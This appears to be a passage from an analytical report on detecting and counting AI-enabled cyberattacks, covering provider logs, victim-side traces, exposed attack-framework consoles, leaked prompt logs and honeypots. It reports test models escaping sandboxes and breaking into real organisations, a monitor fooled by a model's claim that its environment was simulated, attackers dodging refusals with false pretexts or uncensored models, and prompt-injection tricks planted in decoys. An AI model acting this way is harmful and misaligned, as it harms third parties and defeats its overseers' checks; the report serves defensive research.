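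Google's later reports describe a growing role for AI agents. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a shift from asking chatbots for help to having agents orchestrate attacks. In November Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and put the threat at "Stage 5" on its own scale. At this stage, AI models carry out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, in *Google*), which makes the attack semi-autonomous by the definitions used here. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, went furthest in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, saying that every attacker could now be presumed to use AI in some capacity. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but if he is right, analysts will soon learn very little from knowing only whether an attacker used AI,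 and the degree of AI involvement will matter much more.

The OpenAI case concerns a different problem, whether a provider notices when its own model is the attacker. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape from an isolated test environment before breaking into Hugging Face. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, citing public reports, says OpenAI took roughly a week to trace the activity to its own testing. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The victim raised the alarm first even though OpenAI was running the test itself and no customer was deceiving it.

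### A test of sensitivity

Anthropic's search of its own records gives a partial measure of a provider's sensitivity. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar incidents, in which Claude had reached real outside systems during safety tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found three incidents. In each, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real organisations. In one incident, it uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither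 had noticed anything, so the intrusions might never have been discovered without the provider's logs.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts (full records of test runs) for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident was in a set of transcripts that the search had left out, from runs that also had internet access.

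Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first search had therefore found three of the four known incidents, a sensitivity of 75% at most. The true figure would be lower if both searches missed something, and with only four cases it is very uncertain anyway. The fourth incident was in records that Anthropic's reviewers had not thought to search, so better classifiers would not have helped them find it.

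The wider search also produced a huge number of false leads. Fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts came from the seven test runs that made up the four incidents. Anthropic could handle that many transcripts because an AI model did the second reading.

An AI reviewer has weaknesses of its own. When Anthropic tested whether its current monitors would have caught the first three incidents, the results varied:

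| Monitor | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions live | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Classifiers for cyber misuse on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for Claude Code's automatic mode | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the malicious package and caught the others |

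The monitor in the last row failed because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The operators of GTG-1002 had fooled Claude in much the same way, with a story about security testing. A monitor that judges an attack by the explanation that comes with it can be fooled the same way.

Anthropic's own reading of the same transcripts also changed. In July it wrote that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The transcripts were a reliable record of what the model did, but much less reliable evidence of why it did it.

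Customers' misuse is probably harder to find than these incidents. Anthropic knew that the runs in its first search were hacking exercises, and it says Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done. Criminals hide among a vast number of ordinary users and lie about their purpose. Customers' misuse is easier to catch in one respect, because released models have live safeguards and the tests ran without them. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. Nobody has announced a comparable outside check on how well a provider finds misuse by its customers, which would be more useful for surveillance.

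### What the logs leave out

Provider logs miss attackers who run open-weight models, and this gap may grow. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* expects attackers to leave commercial services if open models become about as cost-effective, if most attacks don't need the best models, or if safeguards get too much in the way. Blocking more misuse may therefore drive more attackers to models that nobody monitors. Providers still have good reason to block misuse, but a fall in detected misuse could mean that attackers have moved elsewhere.

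A criminal service that claims to run its own AI model may still depend on commercial ones. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, which was advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. Providers may therefore see more of the underground market than its advertising suggests. It is hard to say how much more, because their logs only cover attackers who use their models.

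Attackers can also split their work across several AI companies. Google found a Chinese-linked group using software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 by the volume and persistence of its activity. If that campaign had been spread across three providers and dozens of accounts, it would have looked much less unusual to each provider. Google says providers can look for the network infrastructure that such pooling services use, and that doing so has helped it disrupt attackers, but it publishes no figures on how often this works. Providers could also compare what they see. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators and findings with industry and government partners, but a shared list of addresses would not by itself reveal an attack whose parts each looked harmless.

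Stolen keys cause a different error, because the provider has the logs but attributes them to the wrong person. The September cases show that Anthropic can sometimes detect this, though it took a while. An intruder can also get access without stealing a key. SecurityBrief describes an attacker who got into an organisation's cloud account and switched on AI services there, making the activity look like that of a legitimate business that had just started using AI. Anthropic says that attackers took the keys from customers and never compromised its own systems, and it urges customers to protect AI keys as carefully as any other password to their live systems. The advice is sound, but it leaves much of the detection to customers who may not be monitoring for misuse.

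Finally, providers decide what the public learns. Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services, and its reports include many embarrassing details, such as the incident its first search missed. But it chooses the cases and withholds most of the transcripts, in part to protect the organisations affected. It also argues that GTG-1002 probably reflects how attackers use other leading models, though it acknowledges that it can see only Claude. Google's reports make this claim more believable because they describe similar behaviour on other systems. But Google also chooses which cases to publish, so its reports can't show how common the behaviour is.

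## What traces do AI attackers leave on victims' systems and on their own?

An attacker who runs an open-weight model never appears in an AI company's logs, but the attack still leaves records on both the victim's machines and the attacker's own. Victims hold many of these records, though few prove that the attacker used a model. The attacker's files can prove it, but researchers mostly get to read them when an attacker has accidentally left a server unsecured.

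### What victims record

Programs control a cloud account by sending it requests called API calls, for example to list stored files, start a server or fetch a password. Amazon Web Services (AWS) records these calls in an audit log called CloudTrail, which shows which identity made each call (a person, or a program with its own login), when, and from what internet address. Endpoint sensors are security programs on laptops and servers that record which other programs run there and what started them. Sign-in logs record who logged in, from where, and whether they gave a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

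Investigators usually have to combine these records. AWS gives its customers an example in which a security team receives alerts about failed operations on user permissions in one region, sign-ins without a second factor, and unusual calls to Amazon's AI service from another region. All the alerts come from one intrusion, which began with a flaw in a web application.

A victim's logs may be missing some records because AWS CloudTrail, for example, doesn't log every read of a stored file unless the customer turns that on. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) describes attackers who reached a business's live passwords and keys even though AWS had blocked some of their API calls. It also describes gaps in CloudTrail that affect detection.

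None of these logs records whether an intruder used AI. An analyst has to infer that from the intruder's behavior, and so needs to know what else could cause the same behavior.

### Bursts of commands

Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an intrusion with CyberStrikeAI, an open-source agentic offensive framework. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs and detecting attacks, presents the CloudTrail record of the intrusion, which involved eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. In one burst, 56 API calls arrived in 141 milliseconds, or one every 2.5 milliseconds.

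A program must have sent those calls as a batch, because neither a person nor a language model could read a reply and write the next command in 2.5 milliseconds. An AI agent may have written or started that program, but a human's script would have left the same burst. The speed is therefore evidence only of automation. Under the draft case definition, the intrusion counts as a probable AI-enabled attack because Elastic linked it to CyberStrikeAI.

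The burst ended before any analyst could have reacted. But the whole intrusion took 16 days, so an alert on the burst might still have come in time to limit the damage, depending on when the burst occurred. Elastic built two detection rules from the case.

A slower but sustained pace may be better evidence of an agent. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour from attackers using ARTEX, the most widely deployed of these frameworks. That averages about one command every 13 seconds, enough time for a model to read each result and choose the next command. A skilled person can keep up that pace for a few minutes, but probably not for an hour.

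Speed can also show in the length of a whole operation. According to the security company Sygnia, a lone attacker used agentic AI to finish in 72 hours a cloud attack that would otherwise have taken weeks (Muncaster, 2026, *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*). The "weeks" are an estimate, since nobody ran the same attack by hand.

Bursts of calls are common in cloud accounts. A standard rule from Elastic raises an alert when one AWS identity makes more than five different discovery calls (calls that only look things up) within ten seconds from the command line. The CyberStrikeAI burst was several hundred times faster than this threshold. Elastic rates the alert as low severity, probably because so much legitimate software triggers it. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* lists the usual innocent causes of a similar alert: scripts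 that take inventory or check compliance, monitoring systems, deployment tools and security scanners. It advises investigators to check whether the identity belongs to a documented automated job and whether the calls match that job's normal work, which is possible only if the company has a list of its automated jobs.

### Many routes at once, and tools that label their work

*Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), by two employees of the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, describes a campaign they call ARTEX-Harvester. Between late October and mid-November 2026 they linked the campaign, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. The operator tried stolen credentials, looked for cloud storage that anyone could open, and probed sign-up pages, password resets and login services.

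The operator used residential proxies, commercial services that relay traffic through home internet connections, so almost every request came from a different address. One target received requests from more than 220 addresses. A defence that blocks an address after several failures would hardly have slowed the attack.

One successful attempt began with stolen credentials for a code repository. The operator used them to read private code, then reached the victim's cloud account through the automated system that builds and tests the code, and copied the account's secrets. In parallel, the operator took a login token from a running application and expanded that access to full control of a cluster of machines.

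People also try many routes into a system from many IP addresses. Criminals sent password-guessing traffic through residential proxies long before AI agents existed. A team of people can try several routes at once, and customers pay authorised testers to do this.

The labels were more distinctive. The operator's tools identified themselves to servers as `pentest-recon`, created workspaces whose names began with `pentest-`, and numbered their tasks in increasing order. Authorised penetration testers also use the word "pentest", so a defender who finds it may well assume a colleague has hired one. The task numbers are stronger evidence because McCarthy and Ramati could correlate them across victims. They also found an unusual build of a software library and overlapping proxies. A testing firm with many clients might leave similar task numbers, but each client could confirm having hired it.

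Huntress also found leaked task numbers in ARTEX intrusions, along with strings containing "zz". Two companies with different customers and sensors saw the same pattern, which makes it more likely that the numbers come from the tool. Investigators can't identify the tool's user from the numbers, because many unrelated operators run ARTEX or one of its hundreds of modified copies.

ARTEX runs on the attacker's server and leaves no program file on the victim's machine, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The article recommends looking for behaviour that carries over from one version to the next, such as sign-in attempts exactly one second apart, though a simple script with a timer would also produce those.

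Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, report a similar mixture of standard tools and distinct operational traces. They work for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into several kinds of platform. If human intruders use the same tools, finding one on a server doesn't show whether the intruder was an agent or a person, so an analyst has to look at how the intruder used it.

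Wiz's product detected ARTEX-Harvester with various rules that don't depend on whether an agentic framework is involved. For example, its sensor raised an alert when someone created a software container with excessive permissions, or when an altered script tried to access cloud credentials. An intruder has to do such things with or without AI, so these rules should stay useful longer than rules that look for labels. This helps victims, but an alert about a container doesn't show whether AI was involved, so it doesn't help anyone count AI-enabled attacks.

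### Employees' agents and false alarms

Many companies now have their own AI agents, which can look like intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined which of the security company's rules coding agents had set off on customers' Windows machines during one week in June 2026. Counted by machine, 56% of the blocked activity involved access to credentials and 29% involved running suspicious code. In one example, Claude Code used a popular add-on to automate a web browser. The add-on decrypted sensitive data saved in the browser, as password thieves do, and Sophos blocked it.

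Another example is more troubling for anyone trying to recognise an attacker's agent. OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official website using a Windows utility that intruders often misuse, and Sophos blocked the download. Codex tried several variations, then switched to a second utility, which Sophos also blocked. Sophos points out that switching methods after a failure used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

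For this reason, the "suspected" tier of the draft case definition needs an extra check. Adaptation can still distinguish an agent from a fixed script, but it doesn't show whether the agent is an intruder's or an employee's, so investigators also have to find out who started it. That may take some work. In a case from Elastic, command shells running under Claude Code on a Mac logged in to a temporary web address, opened a tunnel to the outside and installed a program that would restart by itself. The shells behaved much like malware, even though their parent program was a trusted commercial product.

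Sophos, which calls its data a first pass, gives percentages of alerts but not the number of machines, so readers can't calculate how often an employee's agent causes a false alarm.

The closest thing to a measurement of false positives comes from another review, Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Sophos tagged 86 of its customers' security cases as involving AI. Its analysts then examined each one:

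| What the analysts found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real attacks that exploited AI products or brands, mostly fake installers | 34 |
| Harmless AI developer tools that had set off a rule | 25 |
| Cases that mentioned AI only incidentally | 27 |

The tag was therefore right in 40% of cases if it meant "an attack with some connection to AI", but in none if it meant "an attacker used AI". Sophos analysts found three attacks in which the attacker had used AI or probably had, but they did so through their own investigations and added the cases to the data afterwards. Sophos had designed the tag to cover any AI involvement, so this is not a fair test of a rule built to find AI agents. It shows how misleading a raw count of "AI cases" can be. The predictive value of a better alarm would still depend on how common the attacks it is meant to detect are.

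Two of those three attacks show how much investigators can learn from evidence on a victim's systems. In one, criminals broke in through a remote-access device and deployed ransomware. Sophos found code with wordy comments explaining each step, which is rare in malware that its author has tried to disguise. The attacker tested whether it could write files by methodically creating one file of each common type. The ransomware encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. All of this is consistent with AI-written tools, but Sophos rightly called the evidence circumstantial.

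In the other attack, someone broke into a financial company and installed a program that received commands through a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service. Sophos traced the program to a code repository whose history showed an account named "claude" writing the code alongside a human. This decisive evidence came from the attacker's own repository, which Sophos could read only because the attacker had left it public.

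### Counting control panels

An operator controls ARTEX through a console, a web page hosted on the operator's own server. According to McCarthy and Ramati, ARTEX came with this console open to the internet by default, and many operators never closed it. Several companies continuously scan the internet, contacting address after address and recording the responses. They can recognise an ARTEX console by its favicon, the small icon a browser displays next to a page's title, because every version has the same one.

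Two groups of researchers have counted the consoles. The scanning company Censys published its count on 5 November, as Lake (2026) reports in *ARTEX*. The Hacker News describes the larger count, which covers 1 June to 24 November, and links to research by the security company Intezer.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,465 | Hosts with an exposed ARTEX instance that Censys had detected by early November |
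| about 4,200 | Consoles online in the week to 24 November |
| 7,596 | Consoles that first appeared after ARTEX's developer removed the code from the website GitHub on 8 October |
| 8,427 | All consoles seen since 1 June |

The first two figures resemble what epidemiologists call prevalence, the number of cases that exist at a given time. The other two are closer to incidence, the number of new cases over a period. Comparing Censys's 1,465 with the 8,427 mixes the two measures, so it doesn't show that ARTEX grew sixfold in under three weeks. The larger study's weekly figures are a better guide to growth. Fewer than 10 new consoles a week appeared in August, and between 900 and 1,300 a week after the code came down.

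Removing the code didn't stop ARTEX. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, and people had copied it more than 6,900 times by late November. The cause of the increase in consoles is less clear. Security companies and journalists wrote about ARTEX throughout October and November, and some of the new consoles must belong to people who had read about it and wanted to see how it worked.

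The Hacker News acknowledges that many consoles belong to researchers and to companies' own testers, and that the study's researchers counted addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counts twice. The median console stayed reachable for eight days. That figure may be too low, because most consoles appeared in the last seven weeks of the study and about half of all consoles were still online in its final week. Unless the researchers corrected for this, a console that appeared on 20 November could be recorded as lasting four days at most.

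An ARTEX console shows that someone installed the software, but not whether they aimed it at anyone, had permission, or got in. The number of consoles doesn't measure the number of attacks either, since one operator might use a single console to attack hundreds of organisations and a student might install one and attack none. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the consoles in Censys's count were used alongside other malicious tools. Those consoles are more suspicious, but professional testers also keep collections of attack tools. The headline of Poireault (2026), *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, claims more than a count of consoles can support. The count shows that far more people have ARTEX than the reported campaigns would require, but not how many of them attack anyone.

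### Prompt logs and open servers

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini can leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected many of these logs and related files and published its analysis in August 2026. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had accidentally exposed them online.

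These files can show activity that an AI company would miss. One Spanish-speaking operator had built an agent to attack small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The commercial model the operator first used kept refusing requests, so the operator switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. In at least one case, the agent copied a database with over 1,300 users. The commercial model's provider would have seen some refused requests but no activity after the switch.

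Even an attacker's own files can leave the AI's role unclear. Talos recovered the tools and logs of a Turkish-speaking operator who had broken into file-sharing programs and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 connected at a time. The operator constantly used AI to run servers and repair code, but none of the recovered conversations showed AI being used to create or deploy the mining tools. Finding AI on the server would therefore not have been enough evidence to count the attack as AI-enabled.

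It can also be hard to tell whether the person was an attacker at all. One set of files contained 64 AI sessions from a Brazilian operator whose agent tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website. Some evidence, including a report that named a security company, suggested legitimate consultancy work, but other evidence pointed against it. Other users had clear written rules from a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Talos notes that a user may also falsely claim to be doing legitimate security work to get a model to cooperate; the operators of GTG-1002 did this with Claude.

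The files Talos found are good evidence of how some attackers work but poor evidence for its claim that attackers' use of AI is "exploding", because the number it finds depends on how many people expose their files and how hard Talos looks. Axios reports that the hackers mostly used closed models, which only their owners can run. Talos's method made this result likely, since it collected the files of tools that mainly connect to such models.

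Investigators can learn more from an attacker's whole server than from a prompt log. *BOSSAI* (November 2026), by the backup and security software company Acronis, reconstructs the operation of one person in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents with different roles against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis could examine the operation's entire infrastructure, and it confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical data.

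The commercial models had helped build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses, so the operator turned to open-weight models with their safeguards removed, running on local machines. These were less capable and made many mistakes. The operator had told the agents not to bother anyone with questions, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task. A victim's logs would not have shown why the agents skipped a target.

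Talos found that safeguards barely slowed attackers, whereas Acronis found that they forced this operator to use weaker models. Both can be right about the people they studied, but their disagreement is a reason not to generalise from either.

Investigators can also use servers to learn how much of an attack involved AI, which they should record under the case definition. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three exposed servers that TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, analysed. On the first, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, which tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses and wrote a report on each in the same format. The second belonged to a person who led the attack and used a language model to plan it and develop tools. The third belonged to an experienced operator who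 ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to help write tools and scripts. That operator's victims would have had little chance of noticing any AI. Even with access to the servers' contents, TrendAI couldn't tell which models the attackers had used.

### Whom the scans miss

Scanning for consoles and open servers resembles environmental sampling, in which health agencies test sewage for a virus instead of waiting for patients to see a doctor. Neither method depends on victims or patients reporting anything, which is useful because few victims know that AI was involved. A scan can also be repeated the same way every week, and few other signals in this field are collected by a consistent method.

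A scan for consoles finds only operators who left theirs open, and prompt logs come only from people who exposed them. Groups that keep their consoles behind a private connection or write their own frameworks are missing from the sample, whereas a sewage sample includes nearly everyone in a town. McCarthy and Ramati describe poor security among operators as a trend that has come with these frameworks, but they can't observe how many operators are careful.

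TrendAI's third operator was experienced and kept evidence in good order, but still left a server exposed, so these samples probably include some capable attackers. They are less reliable as a guide to how AI attackers behave in general. For instance, the mistakes that Acronis found in BOSSAI may be typical of AI agents, or of people who leave agents unsupervised and servers exposed.

The bias can also change over time. If the next version of ARTEX kept its console private by default, the console count would drop sharply even if attacks did not. An agency that relied on these counts would need to compare them regularly with a measure attackers control less, such as full investigations at sentinel organisations.

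Most of these findings come from companies that sell security products. *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* (Lake, 2026), written on behalf of Censys, argues that first-hand internet scanning is essential, which is what Censys sells. Wiz reports "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents and mentions in the same article that its product detects them. Vendors gain both from saying that the threat is new and from saying that their existing rules already stop it. Their counts may still be accurate, and they publish details that others can check.

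Sophos's customer data for the year to June 2026 contained no confirmed case of an agent running an attack, while Wiz was tracking a dozen campaigns by November. The spread of ARTEX in the autumn probably explains much of this difference. The type of system observed may also explain some of it, since Wiz monitors cloud accounts and much of Sophos's evidence comes from office computers, where people click on fake installers.

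## Can decoy servers catch AI attackers?

A company that searches its own logs for intruders has to separate them from employees, customers, hired testers and employees' AI agents. A honeypot, or decoy server, avoids most of this work because nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to it. Almost anyone who tries is suspect, apart from search engines, companies that scan the whole internet, and researchers. The defender still has to work out whether the visitor is an AI agent but, unlike an ordinary victim, can choose what the visitor sees and set it a test.

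Simple honeypots give preset replies. They are cheap and safe, but attackers recognise them quickly. More elaborate honeypots run real software, which keeps attackers busy for longer but gives them a real machine to misuse.

### The Palisade experiment

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe one of the first decoys designed to recognise AI agents. They built it at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI systems' ability to attack. They started with Cowrie, an open-source honeypot that imitates a server accepting SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine and run commands on it. They made it advertise a vulnerable version of SSH and changed its default users and replies so it looked less like Cowrie. They put it online at ten addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that suggested government defence systems, and had it listed on Shodan and Censys,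 two search engines for internet-connected machines.

The first test used planted text, a defensive form of prompt injection, which means putting instructions the model may follow in text it reads as data. Reworr and Volkov put such text in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in files. One message, addressed to a language model, told it to send the made-up command "cat8193" before continuing its task. Another said that the command needed a key, the name of the first US president. An ordinary script can't understand either message. If a visitor gave the right answer, the server asked for a poem about the visitor's purpose and goals, to try to draw out the operator's instructions. The researchers made this request second because, in their laboratory tests, agents were more willing to run an odd command than to reveal their instructions.

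A curious person could also read the message and type the command, so the second test was response time. The revised version of the paper set the limit at 1.7 seconds, too short for most people to read the text, understand it and reply. The planted text is still needed to exclude scripts, because about 96% of all interactions with the decoy, including those with simple bots, took less than 1.5 seconds. Palisade calls a visitor that passes the first test a "potential" agent and one that passes both a "confirmed" agent.

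The first paper on Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, from October 2024, reported 813,202 attack attempts and six potential AI agents. The revised version, which covered about three months, reported 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. Dropzone AI, a security company, quoted a later count in 2025, and the project's dashboard has figures up to December 2025.

| Count | Attempts | Potential agents | Potential agents per million attempts |
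|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | 7.4 |
| Early 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | 1.0 |
| During 2025 | over 12.4 million | 9 | 0.7 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 0.8 |

Only three of the 14 passed both tests. The often-quoted rate of one in a million therefore describes SSH attacks on a few decoys in 2024 and early 2025, long before ARTEX and similar frameworks spread in the autumn of 2026.

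### What one in a million counts

The dashboard's figure of 14 potential agents is a count of attempts, which came from seven addresses. Two of those addresses are almost identical and account for six of the attempts, so there may be fewer than seven operators. Under the draft case definition, these would be at most seven cases.

The number of attempts is an even worse measure of the number of attackers. The busiest address made 156,368 attempts, and the ten busiest together made about 808,000, nearly as many as the whole first trial recorded. A few persistent password-guessing bots can therefore lower the rate of AI agents even if the agents don't change. This may be why the rate fell by a factor of seven between the first paper and the revision, although the counts, six and eight, are so small that chance could also explain much of the drop.

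The total also depends on events that have nothing to do with AI. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects attack data from volunteers, published records from an SSH honeypot that received 244,344 probes on 2 May 2026, shortly after a major Linux flaw was disclosed. Later that month, its daily volume dropped by nearly 95%. If a steady number of AI agents had visited throughout, their share of the total would have risen about twentyfold. A count of distinct visitors who passed the test, per decoy per month, would be much more stable.

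The draft case definition also doesn't make clear how to classify these results. A visitor that answers a riddle within 1.7 seconds has left no files or session records, so under a strict reading it is only a suspected case. But the riddle and the time limit were designed to exclude both scripts and people, so passing both is better evidence than commands that merely look adaptive. A visitor that does so should count as a probable case.

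### Do the tests still work?

The time limit is now too strict. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) records a run in which the model Kimi-K3 usually left four to nine seconds between requests while it wrote short texts that a decoy had asked for. The ARTEX intrusions that Huntress described averaged one command every 13 seconds. Palisade's test would probably have classed many such agents as human. A longer limit would catch more of them, but Palisade's second test would then exclude fewer people than it did in 2024.

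The evidence on planted text is more mixed. Pasquini and colleagues built a decoy server using MCP, a standard way for AI agents to connect to outside tools, and planted a message asking the visitor to report which model and software it was using. Five models attacked several versions of the server, three times each. In 30 runs with planted text, no agent gave its real model name. But the agents sent something to the reporting address 27 times, usually an empty message, a placeholder or a false name that the text had supplied. Even an empty message is useful to a surveillance system that only needs to detect whether a language model is present.

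The agents recognised the planted text as a prompt injection, and in 12 of 21 runs they concluded from it that the server was a honeypot. (These figures exclude runs in which the agent had read the word "trap" in a machine name.) The agents carried on attacking but told their operator what they had found. A real operator could then avoid the decoy and warn others about it, which would make later counts too low.

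Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyval*, found a similar drawback with a different design. They built 16 imitation web services, had a language model write the replies, and sent AI hacking agents to attack them. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to these decoys, compared with 30.7 to simpler decoys that followed fixed rules. When the researchers told the decoys' model to try prompt injection on the agents, the average fell to 49.1 requests, and the share of decoys the agents recognised rose from 24% to 50%. The injections also often failed. The agents had been told they might meet a honeypot, so attackers' agents without that warning might be easier to fool.

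#### Tests that look like ordinary work

Pasquini and colleagues propose building the test into the decoy service. Another version of their MCP decoy offers access keys for electricity substations, but visitors must first state which AI model they run on, then submit a log entry, a risk assessment and similar paperwork. Agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the request as hostile during the attack. An ordinary scanner could not write the paperwork, and few human attackers would bother to. In a larger test with 15 models, the method used both the stated name and the writing style to identify the correct model in 90 to 92% of runs.

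An operator can tell an agent to lie about its name, and when the researchers did this, agents complied in 92% of runs. Such lies make it harder to identify the model, but they matter much less for detecting that an AI agent is present, because the agent still has to write the paperwork. The researchers' small live deployment has recorded real attacks, including one by an agent that the decoy identified as DeepSeek-V4.1. They describe such findings as sparse and don't report a rate.

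*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) tested a broader set of defences. Its 15 techniques include false leads, fake credentials meant to expose AI agents, and loops that waste an agent's time. Most do not depend on prompt injection. The defences protected all 11 practice machines in the tests. This is good evidence that deception can stop an agent, but it doesn't measure how many agents a decoy on the open internet would catch or how often it would wrongly flag a person as an AI agent.

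A more aggressive kind of decoy attacks the attacker. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes ArtexPot, seven decoys that the security firm NebuSec built against ARTEX. In laboratory tests, six of them got NebuSec's code to run inside the agent's container (the isolated environment where it works) in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh succeeded in all eight of its runs. None of them needed prompt injection. Code running inside an ARTEX container would be excellent evidence that ARTEX was at work. But Pasquini and colleagues point out that such methods can amount to "hack-back", or breaking into the attacker's machine in return. A public surveillance agency would probably need legal authority to use these decoys, and ARTEX's developers could block them with an update.

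#### Signs that are easy to fake

Mario Candela, a security researcher, planted text and fake credentials in the pages of a decoy website. Within hours, the site received 58 requests in 19 minutes through a single exit of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The visitor switched between three kinds of software, found the fake credentials in hidden comments, sent requests in bursts and changed strategy partway through. Together these signs fit an AI agent well, but a skilled person with a few scripts could produce most of them too. Many people share a Tor exit, so the requests may not all have come from one visitor.

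A visitor's description of itself is even weaker evidence. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* reports that scanners looking for leaked passwords have forged the names of those companies' web crawlers. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 414,210 visits to one online marketplace by bots that posed as AI agents while trying stolen passwords. It also describes a real AI agent that passed for an ordinary desktop browser. A honeypot that relied on these self-descriptions would mistake some ordinary bots for AI agents and miss some real AI agents.

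### Counts from 2026

The best recent count comes from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns network owners about problems. Every day it looks for exposed copies of 15 agentic offensive frameworks. It also runs honeypots around the world, so it can check whether an address that runs a framework has attacked one of them, without asking the visitor anything. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports that more than 80 addresses running a framework attacked its honeypots between 9 and 23 November.

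On 23 November the foundation could see around 4,200 exposed frameworks, and at most about 2% of them had turned up at its honeypots. As with the ARTEX consoles, many of the others may belong to people who aren't attacking anyone. Some operators may attack only chosen targets, and others may use residential proxies, as the operator of ARTEX-Harvester did, so a honeypot would record the proxy's address instead. Some of the 80 could also be false positives, because someone can run an ordinary scanner on the same server as an AI framework. Shadowserver notes that some of the frameworks may be used for authorised testing, although a client's permission wouldn't cover an attack on somebody else's honeypot.

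These 80 addresses in two weeks aren't directly comparable with Palisade's 14 attempts in over a year, because the two projects differ in the size of their networks, the services they imitate and what they count as AI. The figures are consistent with a large increase in AI attacks, but they can't be used to measure it.

#### Decoys that offer AI

Some attackers steal access to AI models, and a decoy server can attract them by appearing to offer a model. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 servers set up to look as though their owners had accidentally left AI models open to anyone. In four weeks, the servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were inventory checks, such as asking which models were available, and only about 6% of the addresses, roughly 680, ever asked a model to write anything. Most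 of the addresses were looking for AI, which a simple script can do, so counting all 11,312 as AI attackers would greatly overstate the number.

Decoys can collect unusually good evidence about the few attackers who go further, because they record the attackers' prompts. In October 2026 the security company Sekoia described an attack on a decoy running Flowise, a platform that connects language models to a company's data and credentials. The attacker stole the decoy's credentials, then tried to turn its AI agent into a hacking assistant and gave it real-world reconnaissance data to analyse. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, based on a worldwide network of AI decoys that recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts, found attackers using exposed AI services to run autonomous agents against real third parties.

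Such a decoy is in effect a small AI provider, and investigators could use its logs to confirm a suspected case if they can match the prompts to an attack. The logs cover some people whom the commercial providers miss. But decoys create an ethical problem, because useful answers may help a visitor attack someone, and visitors will soon leave if the answers are nonsense.

### Whom a decoy attracts

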